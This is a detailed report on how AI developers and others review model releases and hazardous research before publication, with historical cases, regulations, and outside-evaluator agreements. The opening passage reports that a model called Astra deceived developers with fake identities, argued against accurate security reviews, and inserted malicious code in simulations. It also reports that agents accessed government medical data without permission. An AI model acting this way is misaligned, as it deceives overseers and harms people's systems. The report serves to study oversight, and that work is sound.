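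The first serious challenge to Astra's approval came within four weeks, on 28 September, when the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson writes that it created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets it had described as real.

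This bears directly on the release decision. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model and had reported no attempts to attack the tempting targets in its own test. Both results can be accurate because the tests were different. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be almost 3%, and a model in wide use performs far more than 100 tasks.

OpenAI had already partly moved towards this view. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Later that month it corrected some health results after finding a mistake in how it had run the test, and updated several alignment tests. These revisions changed the evidence behind the release decision, and OpenAI could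 reasonably have changed the launch conditions too. The institute's findings give it a much stronger reason to reconsider how far it can rely on Astra's alignment as a safeguard.

New products can also reopen the question. On 29 September, the day after the institute's report, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. Such an agent has more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot that waits for questions, and its owner is less likely to be watching. Dots look like the kind of significant new feature that calls for a fresh review under the framework.

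Someone has to hear about a failure before they can reconsider a release decision because of it. Jackson reports that OpenAI's agents accessed the Australian government's medical data, and that the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. During that time, only people at OpenAI could have reopened a decision based on that evidence.

Companies also reopen decisions to relax them. OpenAI always meant to widen access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, starting with a small group of testers and then adding defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme. Each expansion brings in people the company knows less well. Before approving one, the SAG could ask how many earlier users had tried to misuse the model, how quickly staff had noticed, and whether anyone they banned had regained access.

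## Review of research papers, data and code before publication

A developer can tighten access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a published paper or open weights. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a team can withhold a finding now and still publish it later, whereas trying to hide a finding after publication may only draw attention to it.

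### The choices open to a reviewer

Reviewers need to judge a paper, its data and its code separately, because they can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Someone who would need months to rebuild a piece of software from a description can run the finished code in an afternoon, and someone could use pathogen data to train a model with abilities that the people who collected the data never intended. Research is also easier to release in part than a model is. Researchers can report that a security system has a hole without showing how to get through it, or describe a method and withhold the data.

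| Choice | What outsiders receive | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everything | Anyone can check the work or build defences | Nobody can undo it |
| Delay | Everything, later | Time to repair the weakness | Wasted if nobody uses the time |
| Redact | The result without the full method | A warning, and credit for the authors | Skilled readers may fill the gap |
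| Share with vetted recipients | Full details for approved people | Defenders can work on the problem | A recipient may leak, and someone must run the vetting |
| Withhold | Nothing, or only proof of the date | The longest protection | Others may publish, and outsiders can't correct mistakes |

Even if a paper reports a result without the method, readers learn that the result is possible, and so worth trying to work out how to achieve.

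Withholding a finding also keeps it secret only until another team publishes it, and because of the unilateralist's curse, that will tend to be the least cautious team. Suppose four other teams could make the same discovery, and each has an independent 2% chance every month of making it and publishing. The chance that none of them publishes within a year is 0.98^48, or about 38%. The finding would have an even chance of staying secret for about eight and a half months, which may be long enough to fix software but probably not to develop a vaccine.

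Delaying publication is worthwhile if someone learns or repairs something in the meantime. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it would do 50 units of harm if it is dangerous and 15 units of good if it isn't, so publishing today is worth 2 units on average (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 50). If waiting six months loses 2 units but lets the team learn whether the finding is dangerous, the team can publish only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 10 units on average (0.8 × 15 − 2). If the team learns nothing in those six months, it has lost 2 units and faces the same decision again.

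### Uranium papers in 1940

Physicists faced this problem soon after the discovery of nuclear fission. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to keep quiet about the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because they might make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its measurements that spring. The others then had little reason to hold back, and Szilard's effort failed.

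A second attempt worked better because it went through the journals. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to set up a committee on publication. Editors sent it manuscripts on uranium, specialists read them, and the committee advised whether to hold them back. Compliance was voluntary. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had already published one important paper that June, announcing the discovery of element 93, which dismayed British physicists who saw its military significance.

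Scientists who withheld papers could still get credit for them. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a letter on element 94, now called plutonium, to the *Physical Review* in January 1941. The journal printed it in 1946 with the original date and a note that its authors had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war.

The committee kept the details of fission research out of print, but the absence of papers revealed that the subject mattered. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A company that abruptly stops publishing on one topic also risks revealing that the topic is important.

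The physicists had advantages that AI researchers lack. They were few, most knew one another, and a handful of journals controlled what reached the public. Many also wanted the same side to win the war. Today an author can put a paper online without an editor's approval, so a review has to happen inside the organisation that did the work.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists had a more public dispute over two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed a large share of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had each made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

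The American government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which it had created after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The board has up to 25 members from fields such as molecular biology, public health and national defence. In December 2011 the members unanimously recommended that both groups publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

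Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, so redacting the papers couldn't keep the main finding secret. Public health officials wanted the list of mutations so that they could watch for them in wild viruses, but the government found no practical way in time to share the full papers with the right people. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured eventually publishing both papers in full.

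The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revisions had clarified some points, including that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Members had also heard more about the benefits for surveillance. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce that outcome.

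*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence for it. Influenza researchers had paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, at first for 60 days, and resumed a year later. Wasil and colleagues credit the board's intervention and the pause with allowing time for new safety standards.

The NSABB had good reason to reverse its advice, since it had better evidence in March than in December, and a review has little value if the reviewers can't change their minds. The timing of the process was weaker. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and part of the story was public, so the members could influence only the wording. Their advice also wasn't binding. In 2005 Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published a paper on the 1918 influenza virus even if the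 board had advised against it.

### Committees that review the experiment first

The American government responded by moving the review earlier. Just before the board's March 2012 vote, it issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", research that someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. A second policy in 2014 made research institutions responsible for much of the reviewing. Each institution needed a committee called an Institutional Review Entity, which checked whether a project involved both one of 15 listed agents and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. If so, the committee weighed the risks and benefits and agreed a plan with the funding agency. The plan could cover how the scientists would communicate their results.

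A new policy in May 2024 widened the list of agents and divided the research into two categories:

- Category 1 covers work with listed agents and toxins that could reasonably produce any of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment.
- Category 2 covers work that could make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous to people, or bring back an extinct one. It needs a further review by the federal department that would pay for it.

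Under this scheme, scientists first assess their own projects, and the committee checks their assessment. This depends on scientists recognising a danger in their own work, which Wasil and colleagues say biologists don't usually learn to do.

The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. That deadline passed in early September without a new policy. The order also called for a new framework for screening DNA orders, due on 1 August 2025 according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That autumn, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said the government was still rewriting the framework. The two categories above come from the 2024 policy, so a committee meeting in late 2026 would need to check for a successor before relying on them.

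Whatever replaces it, this kind of policy reaches only a small part of AI research. The government enforces it through research funding, so a company that pays for its own experiments can largely ignore it. The 2024 text also only encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous agents, so an AI developer that wants such a review has to set up its own.

### GPT-2 and staged release

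OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text in a fairly convincing style, in stages during 2019 because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February it published a paper and the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but kept back the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

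Staff could look for misuse at each stage before going on to the next. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers working with the company had also found that readers rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. OpenAI could not undo a stage, but it could have stopped after any of them.

In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own full-size model, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's delay therefore lasted about six months in practice, rather than nine. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy earlier that summer but decided against releasing it after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

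Critics said that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and attracted publicity by doing so. GPT-2 looks harmless now, but OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019. Nine months without apparent harm could mean that the precaution was unnecessary or that it worked. The case is therefore better evidence that a developer can run a staged release than that staging GPT-2's release prevented any harm.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

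Leahy later became chief executive of Conjecture, a London company that works on making AI controllable. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is unusual because it is public. An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Schuett and colleagues expect most AI companies have similar policies but don't publish them.

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. This includes code that trains models faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture is interested in a published technique, since knowing this might lead others to try it.

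Conjecture sorts repositories, projects and sometimes single ideas into three disclosure levels. Staff can share *secret* information only with people on a written list, *private* information with a looser group such as the company or other alignment researchers, and *public* information with anyone. Computer security teams use a similar scheme with four colours, from white for information that can be shared with anyone to red for information that recipients can't pass on.

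Making a project secret is much easier than publishing it. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator, Leahy, should normally agree. To move a project from secret to private, everyone working on it and the coordinator must agree. To make it public, all the members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must agree. These rules stop a single member from publishing over the others' objections, but they also let a single member block the publication of a harmless result.

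The policy gives more detail on procedure than on how to judge whether information is hazardous. It lists five examples of hazardous information and leaves other cases to the coordinator and the project's leader, so two careful people could easily disagree about a new idea. Leahy also decides whether a leak was intentional, or a colleague does if Leahy is the suspect. Anyone found to have leaked intentionally is dismissed.

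Conjecture also tells staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible. This makes theft harder, but it may leave later reviewers without a record of why a project was classed as secret or private. A short sealed note explaining the reasons would add little risk, since the company already keeps a list of who knows each secret.

### A board, a questionnaire and a sealed archive

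Wasil and colleagues studied how biologists, security specialists and nuclear scientists handle sensitive information, and used their findings to make three proposals for AI developers. The first is a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. Before a team publishes a paper or shares a model, the board can recommend full, partial or no publication.

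Most papers would need little attention. Members would read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and, perhaps within two weeks, approve the paper for publication unless they saw a problem. OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to send between three and ten decisions to full review. That estimate is now old, and a developer whose AI agents help write papers could produce many more papers.

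They would also like researchers to consult the board before starting a project, when changing direction is still easy, and the influenza papers show why this matters. They recognise that staff on such a board may fear retaliation for unwelcome advice, but let each company decide whether the advice is binding.

The second proposal is a questionnaire about possible misuse, effects on competition between developers, and alternatives to full disclosure. Wasil and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation and surgery, where studies link checklists to fewer deaths and better communication. The comparison is a bit generous, because surgical staff can confirm most items on their checklist by looking, such as whether they have the right patient, while a paper's effect on competition can't be checked that way. Wasil and colleagues also warn that authors may fill in the form after they have made up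 their minds. RAND has developed a more specialised tool for biology, a two-part, tiered assessment that helps scientists and funders decide whether to disclose a hazardous finding.

Their third proposal, "responsive release", deals with the fear that a rival will get the credit. Robert Hooke solved this in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram, which he could unscramble if anyone else claimed it. A modern team would have its paper digitally time-stamped and store it in an encrypted archive with its reasons for withholding it. If another team published much the same finding, the first team would release its paper. If nobody did so within a set time, the first team could choose to publish.

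This is close to what the *Physical Review* did with Seaborg's letter, and it reduces a selfish reason for haste, though the team that publishes first will still get many of the citations. Someone must also judge whether two findings are similar enough. Reviewers should then reassess the original hazard, since the sealed paper may contain a clearer method or better data than the rival's. Wasil and colleagues suggest letting authors appeal for immediate publication of findings that would help safety researchers.

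### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

The fullest public example of such a review comes from biology. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported a weakness in the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Companies that make DNA to order usually screen the customer and the requested sequence, partly by checking the sequence for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. The researchers found that freely available AI tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the screening often missed them, although computer predictions suggested that many would keep their shape. These were computer studies, so they give only indirect evidence that the altered proteins would still do harm.

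The work began in late 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop and asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann to look into the question. They started with ricin, a well-known toxin, and asked two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their screening against variants of it. Horvitz said in a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of the variants got through.

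Horvitz and Wittmann then shared their first paper privately with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity, the security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team followed security specialists' practice of telling the people who can fix such a flaw before informing the public.

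The first repairs took only a week or two. To check that they worked beyond ricin, the team extended the study to 72 proteins: 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that there were more than 75,000 variants and that the improved software still missed a small fraction. Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the new software.

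Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes consultations with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could repeat the work and build on it, and some wanted restraint. The researchers released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024, and added a good deal of information before *Science* published the final paper in October 2025. They still withheld some details, including some that the journal's reviewers had asked for.

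The researchers decided what to withhold by asking how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, given that the AI tools were already public. Tessa Alexanian, of the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, said on a podcast that the rewritten sequences would save such a person some work, a list showing which of them had passed the screening would save quite a bit more, and the finished code might help most of all. The researchers put these items into three tiers of restricted access and published the rest.

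IBBIS handles the requests. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. The process borrows from how DNA companies check their customers. Alexanian said the team had thought more about what should rule people out than what should let them in, so a scientist with a recognisable institution and a relevant reason should be approved. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can reply if they think it is wrong.

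Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The plan allows IBBIS to lift restrictions once the risk has fallen, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The influenza board needed a similar scheme in 2012 because it had no practical way to give health officials the full papers while withholding them from everyone else.

The process was thorough but not very independent. The authors chose whom to consult and made the first decision about what to withhold, and Alexanian is both an author and a member of the organisation that now controls access. They also brought expertise that an outside committee might have lacked. *Science* came closest to being an independent check because it could reject the paper, and its reviewers pushed for more disclosure.

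The process was also slow. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Part of that time went into inventing a procedure that others can now copy, so the next case should be quicker. The delay did little harm to the companies, which had the repair by mid-2024. Researchers outside the group had to wait longer, and Diggans observed that the AI tools the paper examined were two years old by the time it appeared. He wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. In July 2026 much the same team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), on how far this kind of screening can go as protein design improves.

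### What AI laboratories say about publication

The protein study involved a specific weakness, a known group of defenders and a repair. AI laboratories more often have to judge a training technique that would improve any model, for good or bad purposes, and there is no patch to prevent the bad uses.

Anthropic has said it doesn't treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. In 2023 it said it rarely published work on capabilities. Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks in 2022 to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Neither company has published anything as detailed as Conjecture's rules, so outsiders can't tell how many papers these reviews have stopped.

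When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and methods, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Both reasons may well have been true, but a reader can't tell which details OpenAI would have published if it had no competitors. A company that gives both reasons together also doesn't have to show that safety alone would have justified withholding the details.

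### The reported tightening at Google DeepMind

In 2023, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested to *TIME* that the industry might need to end its culture of open publishing because the technology was becoming dangerous. Two years later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had become much stricter about publishing, mainly to maintain its edge in AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says that certain papers now faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing.

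Outsiders can't tell from a six-month embargo alone whether it is meant to protect the public or Google's lead. Publishing an improvement to how models learn could help both a careless developer and a direct competitor, and a delay would hold back both. The people who approve papers may not clearly separate the two reasons themselves.

Some of the reported cases are easier to classify. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Poor test results for Gemini seem unlikely to help a terrorist. The company also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That case is more ambiguous, because a flaw in a widely used chatbot can be a hazard until someone fixes it. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the company does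 not block papers on security flaws and publishes them after the affected company has had a chance to respond.

These claims come from interviews with people who may have had papers rejected, so they are better evidence that the rules became stricter than of why any particular paper went unpublished. Google, like any company, is entitled to keep trade secrets, but if it describes that secrecy as a safety measure, people will take real safety measures less seriously.

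A company could use a few rules to separate safety restrictions from commercial ones. It could require anyone who withholds a paper as a hazard to name the harm, the people who might cause it, and the event that would end the restriction, such as a repair or a rival's publication. It could also share hazardous findings with the defenders who need them, even those who work for a competitor. In the protein study, Microsoft gave its results to DNA manufacturers that compete with one another, which would make no sense if it were protecting a trade secret. The company could still keep a paper private if it failed these tests, but would have to record that as a commercial decision.

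### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI company, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation. Her complaint is partly self-interested, because companies like hers gain from research that Google pays for, but the research does benefit others. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold2.

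Secrecy may do more harm to safety than to innovation. Outsiders can't correct a mistake in a paper they haven't read, and the mistake may concern the hazard itself. Some years ago, scientists in California reported what they believed was a new kind of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers because no antitoxin seemed to work against it, and shared the sequence with colleagues who might develop one. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The scientists' caution was sensible given what they knew, but other people needed access to the material to show that the restriction was no longer necessary.

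Companies can also be slow to publish safety evidence about their own products. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. Neither company claimed that these documents were too dangerous to publish. Until they appeared, outside researchers had to judge models already in use without the results of their safety tests.

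One argument for secrecy is that openness also helps attackers, who need only one good idea, while defenders may have to repair thousands of systems. This is convincing for a flaw that takes years to fix, but much less so for one that takes a week. It also doesn't apply to most safety test results, which can show the public that a model is dangerous without revealing how to exploit it.

Another reply is that vetted access lets outsiders check the work without releasing it to everyone. The protein study partly supports this, because qualified scientists can request the data and try to refute the findings. How well vetted access works depends on who does the vetting. A company that chose its own readers could exclude its most persistent critics, which is a good reason to have a separate body vet applicants and tell those it rejects why. Vetting also tends to favour people at well-known institutions,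 and some useful critics are students or independent researchers.

Openness can also make a warning more believable. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the study more convincing than earlier warnings. Those warnings had often contained little data, probably because their writers feared spreading a hazard. A reviewer who removes details therefore needs to check that the warning can still persuade the people who would have to act on it and pay for the repair.

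## Laws, auditors and outside evaluators

Most of what the public knows about a developer's review board comes from the developer. Outsiders can check that account by testing a model to see what it can do and how it behaves. They can also audit the company's procedure to see whether the assigned reviewers reviewed the model. The two checks can have opposite results, because a harmless model may have gone on sale without any review, and a board that followed every rule may still have approved a dangerous model on poor evidence.

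Outside evaluators have mostly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that add evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published six months later, described them in much the same way. An assessor following that definition would have no reason to ask for the records of the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

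To find decisions that skipped board review, an auditor needs a list of every decision that required it, taken from a source other than the board, such as engineering records of every model the company switched on. Suppose a company's rules required board review for 200 decisions last year, and staff bypassed the board in ten of them. An auditor who picks 25 of the 200 at random and asks for the paperwork has about a 75% chance of finding at least one missing review. An auditor who samples the board's own files will never find one, because those files contain only the 190 decisions that reached the board.

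### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code's eighth commitment, a signatory must assign people to oversee systemic risks, to own them, to support and monitor the owners, and to provide assurance that the whole process is adequate. This closely resembles the division of work that Schuett borrows from banks and other large companies.

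The Code describes one arrangement that counts as compliance, though it doesn't require a particular kind of board. In this arrangement, a committee of directors or another suitable independent body is responsible for oversight. At least one senior executive, who can't also be in charge of research or product development, is responsible for monitoring. The Code gives "Chief Risk Officer" as an example of a title for this role. Of the laws and codes discussed here, the Code comes closest to prescribing a board and a named role.

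Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework, and explain any lapses. Each company conducts this procedural audit itself and sends the results to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires certain AI developers to publish their procedure for reviewing risk but lets each company choose who carries it out, which could be a committee or a single executive. The law applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model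 or use it extensively in-house, and the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow these procedures.

A company must follow the procedure it publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about following the framework. The state has no inspectors on site, so it relies largely on incident reports and employees to learn of violations. The law protects employees who report a serious danger, and large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter.

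SB 53 also requires developers to send the state a quarterly summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Code calls for a description of how the company has used a model internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies which facts the company must give. A company could truthfully write that it has "robust oversight" without telling the reader anything useful.

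Charnock and colleagues suggest more specific questions, such as which internal uses the company prohibits, roughly how many employees have access to its internal models, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They would also ask how the company updates its rules, for instance after an incident or an outside audit. The company would give the public summaries and share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties. The proposal also draws on earlier research which found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, which suggests that an audit could improve even the reviews that the auditor never looks at.

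New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. As a result, it too relies mainly on a published framework and doesn't require a review board. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York put its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose staff already examine banks.

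Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. This requirement distinguishes it from the EU Code, which concentrates on allocating responsibility, and from the California and New York laws, which concentrate on publication. If auditors check each release for the reviews that the developer promised, they could find the ones that staff skipped. If they mainly repeat the developer's tests, they will learn about its models but very little about its review board.

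### The agreement behind OpenAI's safety committee

California requires one company, OpenAI, to have a review committee. Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its reorganisation in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, the agreement requires an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has that role.

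The committee has apparently used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the reorganisation, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Members also asked many times for information or more data before their final review, and some requests delayed a model. Kolter said nobody pushed back.

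Kolter's court testimony suggests that the committee is more active than the Preparedness Framework requires, and it deserves more weight than a company's description of its own good practice. But as Not For Private Gain acknowledges, the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The group also doubts that the nonprofit is overseeing the business as independently as the 2025 agreements intended, and cites the events around the Hugging Face breach as a warning sign.

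### How OpenAI answers the regulators

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet "various frontier AI laws", but it discusses only California's and the EU's. The framework makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law. Another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides the models in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. This fits the EU Code's preference for oversight by directors. But the people who train and release the models mostly work for the American parent, and OpenAI doesn't explain what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with a launch.

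The SSC and the Irish directors receive important changes to the framework "for oversight", and OpenAI promises to publish those changes with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the updating process. The company will also assess the framework at least once every 12 months and, if it finds that it hasn't followed the EU Code, write a plan to correct the failure. It doesn't promise to publish these assessments, so the public may learn that a rule has changed but not that someone broke it.

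OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on deployments. Neither that document nor the public version of its EU framework identifies the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the executive who does the independent monitoring described in the EU Code, or who provides assurance to the directors. The AI Office may have this information, since the public version of the EU framework is only a summary. OpenAI also says it "may" consult outside experts, but does not commit to doing so.

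The framework is also vague about which internal models it covers. It applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July breach seems to fit that description, but because OpenAI doesn't specify which internal cases count, an outsider couldn't easily show that a particular test needed a review and didn't get one.

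### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and assign responsibility to a board committee. On paper, these commitments go further than California's SB 53, which requires neither the auditor nor the committee.

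The accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would attract bad publicity but no fine. It might still face legal action under consumer law if it continued to claim publicly that it was keeping the promise, because misleading statements can be unlawful even when the original promise was voluntary.

The accord could in principle lead to an audit of procedure. An external auditor examining internal controls would want to know whether the board committee received the reports it was due and whether anyone acted on them. But OpenAI has described its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a passage quoted by ITPro. An assessor could read this narrowly and test only whether a monitor detects bad behaviour.

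### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September Altman made a broader promise, pledging that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company and give them "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their main terms, which thezvi quotes from the announcements, differ a good deal.

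| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
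| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and results, safety-case documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

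Two of the agreements may lead to further assessments. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring but haven't settled its scope. Transluce plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. This would be the closest any of the four agreements comes to examining a review board's work, because even an excellent test may not affect the decision to launch.

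Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its staff can query intermediate versions of a model and see reinforcement learning results, including the rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it looks bad. The same principle applies to redactions in the reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects that conclusion. The reports will also list questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

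Under a stricter rule for what employees tell Apollo, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. The rule is a reasonable protection against rumour, but it works better for some findings than others. Apollo could check the logs for evidence that a model deceived its monitors, but there might be no log to confirm an engineer's claim that a manager had talked a colleague out of raising an objection.

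OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work under their agreement would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. The magazine is not a neutral source, because its parent company is suing OpenAI.

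The agreement gives METR more access than it had in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. For that evaluation, METR received the finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, access to the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR now gets records from the training process, which may show problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

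### Whether the access is what Altman promised

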